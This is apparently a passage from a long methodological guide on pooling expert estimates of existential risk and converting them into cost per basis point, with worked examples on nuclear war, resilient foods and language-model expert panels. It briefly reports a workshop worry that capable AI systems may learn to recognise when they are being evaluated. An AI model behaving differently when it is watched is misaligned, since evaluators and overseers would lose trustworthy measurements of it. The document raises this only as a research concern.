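In IDEA, the analyst usually gives every expert the same weight. The classical model, developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst takes these from the same field as the real questions and mixes the two together. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the analyst does or will soon find out.

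Colson, Megiddo and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, used the model to forecast antibiotic resistance in four European countries. They interviewed experts one at a time by web conference, asked them ten test questions based on surveillance data, and asked them to explain each answer. The experts gave five percentiles for every quantity. An expert's 5th percentile is the value they think the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below.

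Three percentiles (5th, 50th and 95th) are enough to show how the scoring works. They divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. Call these expected shares pᵢ, and call the shares of true answers that actually fell in each interval sᵢ. With N test questions,

I(s, p) = sum of sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

calibration score = 1 − F(2N × I(s, p))

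where F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are intervals. The score is close to 1 when the truth falls where the expert said it would. It is close to 0 when a well-calibrated expert would hardly ever do so badly.

An expert could do well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones:

information score = average over questions of the sum of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / uᵢ)

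Here uᵢ is the share of a background range that lies in interval i. The background range covers every expert's answers and the truth, plus 10 per cent at each end. Finally,

weight = calibration score × information score, or zero if calibration is below a cutoff

and the analyst scales the weights to add up to one.

Suppose two experts answer ten test questions, all with a background range of 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert gives the same three percentiles for every question.

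| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 20, 40, 70 | 35, 40, 50 |
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.39 | 1.45 |
| Weight without a cutoff | 99% | 1% |

The confident expert's answers are almost four times as informative, but six of the ten true values fell outside the expert's ranges, which should have missed only one. Differences in calibration usually outweigh differences in information in this way because information scores vary much less. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, which examines a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease, describes even a twofold difference in information as very noticeable.

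Colson and colleagues count more than 80 applications of the classical model, including forecasts of volcanic activity and invasive species. Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies as evidence that weighting experts by performance can improve on a simple group average.

The dispute is over whether the weights help with questions that weren't used to set them. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the pooled answers the best score on the test questions, so performance weights will tend to look better than equal weights on those questions even if the experts differ only by luck. A fairer check sets the weights on some of the test questions and scores the pooled answers on the rest. Colson and colleagues report that the method has passed through both kinds of evaluation, but Cooke is one of them, so their assessment isn't independent. With only ten test questions, an even split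 would leave five for setting the weights and five for scoring, and one lucky expert could change the result.

Critics and users of weighting have also disagreed about what goes into the weights. Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal wrote that a study of sea-level rise had weighted experts partly by how they rated their own expertise. In *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, the study's researchers replied that they had collected the self-ratings but had not used them. That was the right choice if Hemming and colleagues are correct that experience, self-ratings and peers' recommendations often fail to predict who will judge well.

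The main difficulty in using test questions to weight experts on existential risk is finding ones that resemble the real question. If a virologist gives excellent ranges for the number of laboratory infections last year, that is little reason to give more weight to their opinion on whether survivors of a pandemic would rebuild.

### What to borrow for six interviews

An evaluator with a few weeks and six interviews cannot run a full study, but can copy the cheapest parts:

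1. Send every expert the same written question and definitions.
2. During the call, ask for the lowest value, the highest value and the best guess, in that order.
3. Ask five short test questions, with 90 per cent ranges.
4. After the last call, email everyone one anonymous page giving the six answers and the best reasons for the high and low ones.
5. Ask for a second private estimate, and for the reason behind any change.
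6. Pool the second estimates with equal weights, and keep the first ones.

The fourth and fifth steps need only a page of writing and perhaps 15 minutes from each expert. They can also reveal that one expert counted only reported infections while another included unreported ones.

Five test questions are too few to set weights, but they can reveal severe overconfidence. A well-calibrated expert has about an 8 per cent chance of missing two or more of five 90 per cent ranges, and less than a 1 per cent chance of missing three or more. If someone misses three or more, the evaluator should treat that person's other ranges as too narrow. The evaluator still learns little about whether that person's best guesses are too high or too low.

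### How many independent opinions

Pooling works because some experts guess too high, others guess too low, and the errors partly cancel. If every expert makes the same mistake, averaging does not remove it. Kantor retells an old joke in which 1,000 people estimate the size of the emperor's nose. The statistical error of their average might be quite small, even if none of them knows anything about the emperor.

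The effective number of opinions measures how much repetition there is. Suppose each expert's error has variance v, and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The average of n such experts has an error variance of

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m independent experts it would be v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 20/(1 + 19 × 0.5) = 1.9 independent ones. As more experts are added, this number approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so even a thousand such experts would be worth less than two independent ones.

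| Correlation of errors | 6 experts | 20 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20 | None |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The formula assumes that the experts are equally accurate and equally correlated with one another, but the basic point holds without these assumptions. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

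The evaluator needs to know how correlated the experts' errors are (r), not how much the experts agree. Six engineers may all say that a bridge will hold because each of them did a sound calculation showing that it will. The evaluator therefore cannot work out r from a single set of answers and has to ask where each answer came from.

Experts' errors can be correlated because they have read the same sources, a problem Clemen studied in *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987). Suppose six experts rely on the same report about laboratory infections. Each expert's error then has a common part, from mistakes in the report, and a personal part, from how that expert interpreted it. The correlation r between any two experts' errors is the common part's share of the total variance. If the two parts have equal variance, r is 0.5 and the six experts provide as much information as about 1.7 independent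 experts.

Employers and funders can raise r further. Colleagues discuss a question over lunch until the organisation has a usual answer, and people who find that answer absurd may not apply for jobs there. If a funder mainly supports researchers who think a danger is serious, even grantees who have never met will tend to err in the same direction. Formal procedures do not prevent this. The panel for *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, a study that used IDEA, had 33 members from eight countries, but they were recruited through the project team and recommendations from earlier recruits.

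An outsider can therefore add more than several additional insiders. If the errors of six connected experts have a correlation of 0.5, a seventh from the same network raises the effective number of experts only from 1.71 to 1.75. An equally accurate expert whose errors are unrelated to theirs could raise it to 2.71, if the evaluator gives this person about 37 per cent of the weight (1/2.71). Weighting all seven equally would give the outsider 14 per cent and raise the effective number to only 2.2.

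An evaluator can list each expert's main sources, employer, funders and regular contacts on the subject, then group experts whose lists overlap heavily. If six experts fall into three groups, a reasonable approximation is to pool their opinions within each group and then across groups. Repeating the calculation for several values of r is also useful, because the true value is probably unknown.

The remaining interviews can still be useful when the effective number is low. The sixth expert may add almost nothing to the average but mention that the ministry tried the same training scheme ten years ago.

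### Deference and independent impressions

Experts deliberately repeat one another. Someone who has studied vaccines for 20 years may have no view of their own on whether a pandemic could cause extinction, and may sensibly adopt the estimate of a colleague who has studied that question. An evaluator who interviews both counts the colleague's opinion twice.

This can change the pooled answer as well as exaggerate its certainty. In the earlier example, where three experts said 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent, suppose the third is famous. If the other two hear the third's figure and move halfway towards it in log odds, their answers become 1.04 and 3.2 per cent, and the geometric mean of odds rises from 1.03 to 3.3 per cent. The answers are also much closer together, so the panel looks more certain even though nobody has learned anything about pathogens.

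An evaluator can avoid much of this by asking for two numbers. An independent impression is what an expert would believe from the evidence and arguments they understand themselves, leaving aside what other people think. An all-things-considered view takes those opinions into account. The questions could be:

- "Ignoring what other people believe, what probability would you give?"
- "What probability would you actually bet on?"
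- "If the two differ, whose opinion moved you?"

An expert should usually act on their all-things-considered view, which takes other people's opinions into account, because those people may know things the expert doesn't. The evaluator should mainly pool the experts' independent impressions, because pooling their all-things-considered views would count influential people's opinions several times. If an expert has no independent impression, the evaluator can record that and interview the person the expert relies on.

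Experts cannot fully separate their own impressions from other people's views, because their sense of which arguments are plausible comes partly from teachers and colleagues. When McLean asked AI safety experts to answer from their own understanding, he could reduce deliberate deference but could not remove the effect of their having read the same books. An evaluator should still assume some correlation between independent impressions.

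All-things-considered views are useful when an expert knows the opinions of people the evaluator cannot reach. A retired official might have heard the private judgements of a dozen colleagues who are not allowed to give interviews. The evaluator can include those judgements as second-hand evidence, as long as none of the colleagues is already in the sample.

### A survey of AI safety leaders

A survey of attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security is a good example of a connected panel. The organisers collected the answers in February 2026, before the meeting, and published the answers of the 59 people who gave permission. They described the attendees as leaders and key thinkers in existential risk and AI safety.

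The survey asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25 per cent, the mean was 34 per cent, and individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. Some of the range came from the question's wording. A few respondents said that humans could permanently lose power without the future being bad, so the question covered more than existential catastrophes.

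The standard deviation was 24.2 percentage points. If the 59 answers were independent, the standard error of the mean would be 24.2/√59, or about 3 points. But an error shared by all respondents would not show up in the spread of their answers, so this figure would leave it out. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the shared part would be as large as the individual part, and the standard error would be about 24 points. The 59 answers would then be about as informative as two independent ones. The 0.5 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real correlation.

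There are reasons to expect it to be well above zero. A critic argued that the organisers had partly chosen people who shared one cluster of views, and had promoted essays by influential figures before asking for opinions. Those essays favoured more work on AI-enabled takeovers by humans, and 43 of the 59 respondents then said the field should direct more resources to such risks. One organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the essays, and that respondents had a wide range of views. This weakens the claim that the essays produced the result, but the choice of invitees still matters, because someone who thinks existential risk is a distraction was unlikely to be on the list.

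The survey is useful evidence of what this community believes and where its members disagree, but much weaker evidence of how likely extinction is. An evaluator who has already interviewed five people from the same community should not count the survey as 59 more opinions.

### Panels of language models

Language models offer a cheap way to enlarge a panel. Lorenz and Fritz tested a version of Delphi in which models filled every role. Each panel had five simulated experts with different professional backgrounds, such as a malware specialist and a former intelligence analyst. A model acting as mediator summarised the experts' answers, and the experts then revised their answers.

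One test asked the panels to predict AI agents' success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks, given the results of other agents. Predictions from the two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the actual rates and average errors of about 5 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents' results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Most of the models' accuracy disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the predictions had relied on prior information about them.

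The model panels also came fairly close to human experts on some questions. In a study of malware development, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one human panel by an average of 5 points, while two human panels differed by 16.6. The results were worse for distant events. The two model panels' median estimates of how much ice sheets will contribute to sea-level rise by 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6. Existential-risk questions are more like the sea-level question than like predicting a benchmark score from similar scores.

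Experts simulated by giving one model different job titles are not independent. In one test, simulated experts running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points before mediation and 0.5 after it. The same character running on two different models differed by 4.8 points before mediation and 4.4 after it, so most of the remaining disagreement was between models. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the differences between models as signs of uncertainty, instead of the final spread within a panel.

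Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 fairly small models to estimate quantities that people can only approximate, and collected 2.5 million answers. Each model tended to repeat the same mistake on a question, so 30 answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent answers. Thirty answers correlated as strongly as those from different models would be worth about 1.65. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread within teams by 93 per cent but left the shared error unchanged, so the convergence was not a sign of accuracy.

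Larger models also share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Kohli's corresponding figure for human judges was 5.79. The models' majority vote was only 0.2 points more accurate than the best single model, and on two other sets the best single model beat the panel.

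The evidence on forecasting points the same way, but is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by three older models on 568 questions with known answers and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which means the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. However, some correlation comes from luck, because when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they worked separately. The figure of 0.77 therefore probably overstates how much the models' reasoning overlaps, and the comparison with people is only fair if the human figures include the same effect.

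Specialists in AI risk have mixed feelings about simulated experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Some worried that the approach was new and lacked empirical validation, but there was also a strong desire to test it, because human experts are scarce and expensive. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity when AI systems estimate the dangers of similar AI systems, especially if more capable ones learn to recognise when they are being evaluated. They also expect policymakers to trust simulated experts less than human ones, even when both forecast equally well. They recommend combining automated estimates with human oversight, and prioritise comparing different models over comparing prompts.

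The workshop did not measure independence, but the other studies give little reason to count a simulated panel as several people. An evaluator could put a question to a few different models and treat the pooled result as roughly one extra opinion, giving it less weight on questions far from anything measured. Models may be more useful for finding faults in the question. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's tests, most of the simulated experts confused the average ransom over all successful attacks with the average among victims who paid. Their written reasons revealed the ambiguity, and rewording the question largely removed the error. An evaluator can check for such faults before taking an hour of a human expert's time.

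Human experts may also become less independent if they consult the same models. Spiro looked for this on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, by following 179 questions that were open before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but this was explained by the forecasts becoming more accurate. The study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated, and it covered unusually skilled forecasters in the first months after the release. An evaluator can ask each expert whether they consulted a language model and record the answer beside their other sources.

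## From expert estimates to risk reduced per dollar

Once an evaluator has pooled the experts' answers, a short formula converts them into the risk that a grant would remove:

risk reduced = baseline risk × relative risk reduction × (probability with the money − probability without it)

The baseline risk is the chance of the catastrophe if the world carries on as it is. The relative risk reduction is the fraction of that risk the project would remove if carried out. The two probabilities in brackets are the chances that somebody carries out the project with and without the grant, and their difference is the grant's effect on that chance. Dividing the cost of the grant by the result in basis points gives the cost per basis point.

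### The nuclear survey

A survey on nuclear war got every input from the same people. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 specialists to find the questions on which experts disagreed, then wrote two questionnaires. The participants were 110 experts in nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters. Each expert had at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. To get a range of opinion, the researchers asked prospective participants to nominate two people who shared their views on nuclear risk and two who did not. Very few of the experts came from eastern Europe or eastern Asia, which is a serious gap in a study of Russia, China and the Koreas.

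The first questionnaire asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The second, which 109 of the experts and 39 of the superforecasters completed, covered policies that might prevent this. Participants estimated how much each policy would change the risk and how likely governments were to adopt it, both as things stood and if a non-profit team had $500 million to spend on getting it adopted. The median participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires.

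Both groups liked crisis communications networks and failsafe reviews best. A crisis communications network is a secure system through which the leaders of all nuclear-armed states could talk in pairs or together. In a failsafe review, each of these states looks for ways it might use nuclear weapons by accident or mistake, and plans how to prevent that.

| | Network: experts | Network: superforecasters | Reviews: experts | Reviews: superforecasters |
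|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Relative risk reduction | 25% | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| Probability with $500 million | 25% | 18% | 30% | 10% |
| Probability without it | 15% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Risk reduced (basis points) | 12.5 | 1.2 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Cost per basis point | $40 million | $417 million | $33 million | $1.7 billion |

The first four rows are published medians. The last two apply the formula to those medians and are not in the study. For the network, the experts' figures give 0.05 × 0.25 × (0.25 − 0.15) = 0.00125, or 12.5 basis points, and $500 million divided by 12.5 is $40 million per basis point.

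The superforecasters' estimates imply a cost per unit of risk reduced that is ten times the experts' for the network and 50 times for the reviews. Their lower estimate of the baseline risk explains only a factor of five in each case. For the reviews, they also expected half the relative effect and thought the money would raise the chance of adoption by 3 percentage points, compared with the experts' 15.

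### What the calculation leaves out

Multiplying the median or average answers to separate questions can give a different result from multiplying each expert's answers first and then taking the median or average. In the survey, the median of the experts' individual results was a 0.85 percentage point reduction in risk from the network, but multiplying the separate medians gives 1.25. For the reviews, the median of the individual results was 0.5 points, and the separate medians multiply to 1. With the smaller reductions, the network costs $59 million per basis point and the reviews cost $67 million, so the network becomes the better buy.

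The same problem affects the probability of adoption. The median expert thought funding would multiply the network's chances by 1.4, but the medians in the table imply 1.67. If the money raises the probability from 15 to only 21 per cent, the cost of the network rises again, to about $98 million, and that figure is still calculated by multiplying medians.

The formula also requires causal effects, but people who imagine a policy being adopted tend to infer other changes in the world too. If Russia and the United States signed an arms treaty, relations between them would probably have improved already, and that improvement would lower the risk whatever the treaty did. Williams and colleagues told participants to count only what the policy itself would change. This was the right instruction, but nobody can check how well they followed it. In an interview, an evaluator could ask the expert to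 imagine that a coin toss had decided whether governments adopted the policy.

A funder who pays for several policies cannot add up their separate effects. If the six general policies in the survey worked independently, together they would cut the risk by 65 per cent, based on the experts' median estimate for each (1 − 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.91 × 0.90). The median expert expected all six to cut it by 50 per cent, presumably because some of the policies would prevent the same wars.

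Some costs and benefits are missing. The $500 million pays only for getting the policy adopted, not for the governments' work of building and running the network. The survey also leaves out any benefit after 2045.

The largest omission is the step from 10 million deaths to an existential catastrophe. Humanity would almost certainly survive a war that killed 10 million people, so the formula needs another factor:

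existential risk reduced = risk reduced × probability that the event becomes an existential catastrophe

If that probability were 1 per cent, the network would cost $4 billion per basis point of existential risk reduced, instead of $40 million, based on the experts' median estimates. The survey did not cover this probability. Multiplying by it also assumes that the network would prevent the worst wars in the same proportion as the others. Williams and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness because unlikely wars far larger than their threshold probably account for much of the value of preventing nuclear war.

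### Using ranges instead of single numbers

An expert who says "2 per cent" usually has a range in mind, and an evaluator can carry that range through the formula with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one plausible value for each input, multiplies the values together and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the products shows how uncertain the answer is.

The ranges for small probabilities are usually lopsided. If the best guess is 1 per cent, the truth could be 5 points higher but cannot be 5 points lower. Many modellers therefore use a lognormal distribution, on which the truth is as likely to be five times the best guess as a fifth of it. If σ is the standard deviation of the quantity's natural logarithm, then

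mean / median = e^(σ²/2)

Multiplying independent quantities adds the variances of their logarithms. If three independent lognormal factors each have σ = 1, the logarithm of their product has a variance of 3, and the product's mean is e^1.5 (about 4.5) times its median.

Suppose an evaluator is considering a $2 million grant for the imagined training scheme for virus laboratories. The best guesses are a baseline risk of 1 per cent, a relative reduction of 2 per cent and a 5-percentage-point increase in the chance that the scheme goes ahead. With σ = 1, each has a 90 per cent range from about a fifth of the best guess to five times it. The median risk reduction is 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 basis points, which costs $20 million per basis point. The mean is 0.45 basis points, which costs about $4.5 million per basis point. The grant looks more than four times as good on the mean as on the median,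 although both figures come from the same estimates.

The mean is the right figure for a funder who wants to reduce risk as much as possible on average, because it includes the small chance of a large effect. But it depends heavily on the values the evaluator knows least about. In this example, the highest tenth of the draws contributes about two thirds of the mean, and four in five draws fall below it. An evaluator can report both figures. Before relying on either, they should apply shrinkage, which moves a noisy estimate towards what is typical of similar projects.

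A σ of 1 is also small for this subject. The middle half of the nuclear experts' risk estimates ran from 1 to 18.5 per cent, which corresponds to a σ of about 2.2. With that σ, a lognormal distribution with a median of 5 per cent would put about 8 per cent of its draws above 100 per cent. A beta distribution suits such inputs better because it stays between 0 and 1.

Simulations also tend to treat the inputs as independent. If training helps more in worlds where laboratories are unusually dangerous, the high draws will coincide. If the logarithms of each pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.5, the mean in the example would be about 20 times the median instead of 4.5 times.

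Finally, for a grant of fixed size, the evaluator should average the risk reduction first and then divide the cost by that average, because averaging the cost per unit of risk reduction can give a very different answer. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, simulated what AI safety researchers as a group have spent per basis point of existential risk removed. The median was $26.7 million, but the mean was about $94 billion, because in a few draws the researchers had achieved almost nothing, and dividing by a number close to zero gives an enormous cost. In the same model, averaging the basis points removed per million dollars gives 0.136, which is equivalent to $7.4 million per basis point.

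### Estimates for resilient foods

Food production after a nuclear war is one of the few subjects on which separate teams have published estimates of this kind. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Resilient foods are those that people could still produce in large quantities, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022), Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues estimated the value of researching and planning for these foods and compared it with the value of work on AI safety. Several of the researchers were associated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies such foods.

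The model expresses benefits as a share of humanity's long-term potential, so a gain of 0.01 per cent corresponds roughly to reducing existential risk by one basis point. It has two versions. David Denkenberger chose the inputs for one, partly from a poll, and his co-author Anders Sandberg chose those for the other. The table gives the average values.

| Input | Version with the poll | Where it came from | Sandberg's version |
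|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | A fault-tree study, adjusted for the absence of war since 1975 | 0.5% |
| Potential lost in such a war | 42% | Poll | 7% |
| Potential lost if food output suddenly falls by 10% | 13% | Poll | 0.03% |
| Share of the war loss that preparation would prevent | 30% | Poll | 20% |
| Cost of preparation | $80 million | An earlier paper | $40 million |
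| Years for which it stays useful | 20 | The same paper | About 75 |

Multiplying the inputs gives a rough check. In the version with the poll, 0.006 × 20 × 0.42 × 0.30 is about 0.015, or 150 basis points for $80 million. That is about $500,000 per basis point, counting nuclear war alone. The simulated range is about $50,000 to $50 million per basis point, and Sandberg's is about $125,000 to $3.3 million.

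The polled inputs have the weakest support. ALLFED sent its questions to 32 researchers and eight replied. Four were affiliated with ALLFED, and two were among the paper's authors. ALLFED asked for the "additional percent mitigation" from spending $100 million, which assumes that the money would do some good. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge these problems and expect that they made resilient foods look better. Eight overlapping opinions might be worth two or three independent ones. Yet the result in this version depended most on a polled input, the loss of potential from a 10 per cent fall in food output. Sandberg's figure for that loss was more than 400 times lower.

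The poll did not cover the chance of war, the cost, how long the preparation would stay useful, or anything in the AI safety model. Some of these inputs were cautious. For example, the chance of war in the version that uses the poll includes only a war between Russia and the United States that begins because one side wrongly believes it is under attack.

The paper's main result is that the next dollar spent on resilient foods would do more good than one spent on AI safety, with 98 per cent confidence in the version with the poll and 99 per cent in Sandberg's. For the 100 millionth dollar, the figures are 84 and 93 per cent. These percentages assume that the models are right. Denkenberger and colleagues write that uncertainty about the models and the underlying theory greatly reduces their overall confidence.

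In a public review, *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"*, the cost-effectiveness analyst Alex Bates (2023) thought it absurd on its face that about $86 million could remove some 40 per cent of the harm of a full-scale nuclear war. The model seemed to include no cost for spreading the knowledge or supplying raw materials, and to assume that food distribution systems would survive. He also described Sandberg's version as a survey with one respondent. The paper compared resilient foods only with AI safety, so they could look good merely because the case for AI safety was poor.

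Bates and the paper's authors also disagreed about how much the first dollars achieve. The paper assumes logarithmic returns, in which each doubling of total spending brings the same gain, so early dollars achieve the most. Bates objected that money spent on inventing a food achieves nothing until there is enough to finish inventing it. The authors replied that early research is cheap and raises the chance that later work succeeds. Both could be right about different tasks, and an evaluator can settle much of this by asking what the next $1 million would buy.

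In their reply accompanying the preprint *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, the authors agreed that their cost figure, which they had since raised, had probably been too low. They said Sandberg had not seen the other version's inputs. They also gave a median gain of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of humanity's potential per dollar and converted it to 500 basis points per billion dollars. The correct conversion is 2,000 basis points per billion dollars, or $500,000 per basis point.

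Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun*, a quick study from 2022, reached a much less favourable figure for a narrower project, a series of pilots to show that resilient foods can be scaled up quickly. Its researcher, a generalist who spent 15 to 20 hours on it, estimated a cost of about $260 million per basis point, with a rough 70 per cent range of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The inputs were:

- an existential risk from nuclear war of 0.18 per cent this century
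- a 15 to 60 per cent chance that the pilots lead to strong food plans
- a 5 to 30 per cent reduction in the risk from nuclear winter if they do
- a cost of $10 million to $100 million

The midpoints of these ranges give about $47 million per basis point, less than a fifth of the published figure. The gap is probably because the software averaged the simulated costs, which inflates the answer in the same way as in NunoSempere's model. The model also gave a different answer each time it ran, sometimes a negative one. The researcher discarded the negative answers and took the median of 11 others.

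Rethink Priorities judged ALLFED's estimates about 100 times more optimistic than its own. Much of the gap comes from one input, the chance that a full-scale nuclear war leads to existential catastrophe. Rethink Priorities put it at 0.12 to 2 per cent, while the range in the version with the poll was 1 to 90 per cent. The researcher suspected that ALLFED's respondents had considered every long-term effect of a war, while the lower figure mainly reflected food shortages. If so, part of the disagreement is about what the question meant, and one follow-up question might have resolved it.

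Neither model fully accounts for the possibility that preparation might do harm. Denkenberger and colleagues deduct a few per cent because leaders with a food plan might fear war less, but their calculation cannot produce a negative total. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities study estimated that preventing food shocks worldwide would be worth 37.8 basis points, with a 90 per cent range from −73.7 to 201. An evaluator who thinks a project could backfire should use distributions that extend below zero.

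### Funding bars

A cost per basis point becomes useful when a funder has a bar to compare it with. People have proposed very different ones:

| Bar per basis point | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| $5.4 million | NunoSempere: all the money available for reducing existential risk, divided by all the risk |
| $26.7 million | NunoSempere: the median cost for AI safety researchers as a group |
| $100 million and $500 million | Rethink Priorities' stricter and median bars in 2022 |
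| $100 million to $1 billion | The researcher Linch Zhang's gut feeling about available grants in 2021 |
| About $3 billion | NunoSempere: the largest effort humanity could plausibly make, divided by all the risk |
| $20 billion | A figure that Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy gave in an interview |

NunoSempere's lowest bar is about $5.4 million per basis point of risk removed. This is the average cost if funders have $3 billion to $15 billion, the total risk is 7 to 30 per cent, and spending all the money would remove all the risk. Any project that costs less per basis point is an excellent find. The bar of $3 billion per basis point is based on employing 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years to reduce a risk of 100 per cent to zero. If a small project costs more than $3 billion per basis point, something is probably wrong with it.

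According to NunoSempere, $20 billion is roughly the price at which reducing existential risk would still beat spending the money on global health. A funder who has already decided to work on existential risk should instead ask what else the same money could buy. NunoSempere gives the example of headphones worth at least $6,000 to their owner, who would still be foolish to pay that much when excellent ones cost less than $500.

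None of these bars is a safe guide to what a funder will pay now. Rethink Priorities warned that its figures were probably out of date after the funding available changed in late 2022. Zhang, a colleague, commented on that study, so the similarity between his range and its bars is not independent support for either. NunoSempere published in July 2026 but did the work several years earlier, assuming Open Philanthropy had about $10 billion. The lowest bar rises in proportion to the money available if the risk stays the same. An evaluator should ask the funder what its current bar is and whether it refers to extinction, existential catastrophe or a lesser event.

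Whether the nuclear communications network would clear these bars depends almost entirely on how likely such a war is to lead to existential catastrophe, which the survey leaves out. Using the experts' medians, the network costs $40 million for each basis point it cuts from the risk of a war that kills more than 10 million people. If 42 per cent of such wars led to existential catastrophe, as the average answer in ALLFED's poll would suggest, the network would cost about $95 million per basis point of existential risk and clear both of Rethink Priorities' bars. At 2 per cent, the top of Rethink Priorities' range, it would cost $2 billion and clear only the last two bars in the table. At 0.12 per cent, it would cost $33 billion and clear none. The true percentage is probably lower than these sources suggest, since both estimates are for a full-scale war, which could kill far more than 10 million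 people.

The bars also leave out the lives a project saves in the near term. On the experts' medians, the $500 million would save at least 12,500 lives on average (0.00125 × 10 million), at $40,000 each. NunoSempere estimates that the cheapest way to save a life today costs about $5,000, so the network would look expensive by comparison. If the typical war it prevented would have killed 100 million people, the cost would fall to $4,000 a life. A funder who cares about both present and future people might support the network even if it missed a bar for existential risk.

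### Detailed models or judgement

It is reasonable to ask whether funders should build models at all when estimates are this uncertain. A 2024 forum post, *Should Open Philanthropy build detailed quantitative models which estimate global catastrophic risk?*, pointed out that the funder had spent $828 million on such risks without publishing a detailed model of how large they were. It called for models that estimate the chance of a given loss of population or economic output in a year, both to guide work on each risk and to compare causes. One reader suggested that Joseph Carlsmith's long report on AI risk already met the request. The questioner replied that Carlsmith had guessed the probabilities he multiplied, and that his main aim was to set out the arguments. The questioner also thought Open Philanthropy probably had simple, unpublished models.

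Williams and colleagues defend putting numbers on such risks, despite their warning about cost-effectiveness. In 1961, American military chiefs gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a 30 per cent chance of success but described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean the odds were good. Readers in a 2018 survey interpreted "a real possibility" as anything from 20 to 80 per cent. In another study, precise forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them into broad categories. These examples are good reasons to ask experts for numbers, but weaker reasons to build a large model, because the forecasts in the rounding study were about ordinary geopolitical events.

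Those who prefer judgement can point out that a number may look more certain than it is, and that a complicated model can hide its weakest input. NunoSempere, who has built many such models, recommends relying on expert intuition only in moderation. But NunoSempere is also cautious about estimating existential risk directly, because even the estimator may not trust the result, and favours estimating intermediate results, such as useful research papers or policy changes, and checking whether a project is clearly above or below a bar. NunoSempere rejects scoring projects on a checklist, because a project with twice the score isn't necessarily worth twice as much.

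Adding detail to a model helps most when there is data for the added parts. A fault tree for false alarms can use records of past alarms, and a cost model can use quotes from suppliers. Adding 20 more variables to the resilient-foods model would not have helped much, because the result would still have depended mainly on eight people's guesses about humanity's long-term future. For most grants, the three-factor formula with a range for each input is enough, and the evaluator can use the time saved to study whichever input changes the answer most.

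Even a crude model can show where people disagree. Rethink Priorities' researcher gave the $260 million figure little weight, and relied more on the fact that the project had several plausible ways to help and few ways to do harm. But because both teams had written down their inputs, the researcher could trace much of the hundredfold gap to their different estimates of the chance that a nuclear war ends in existential catastrophe. If both had relied on judgement alone, a funder would have learned only that ALLFED thought more highly of the project.

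## Correcting estimates that are likely to be too high

The simulation's mean result implies that the imagined training scheme for virus laboratories would remove a basis point of risk for about $4.5 million, which beats even the strictest proposed funding bar. A funder should be suspicious of such a good result, because few projects are that good and rough estimates of a project's value are often far too high. An evaluator can work out how suspicious to be by comparing the estimate with what similar projects usually achieve.

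### Shrinkage

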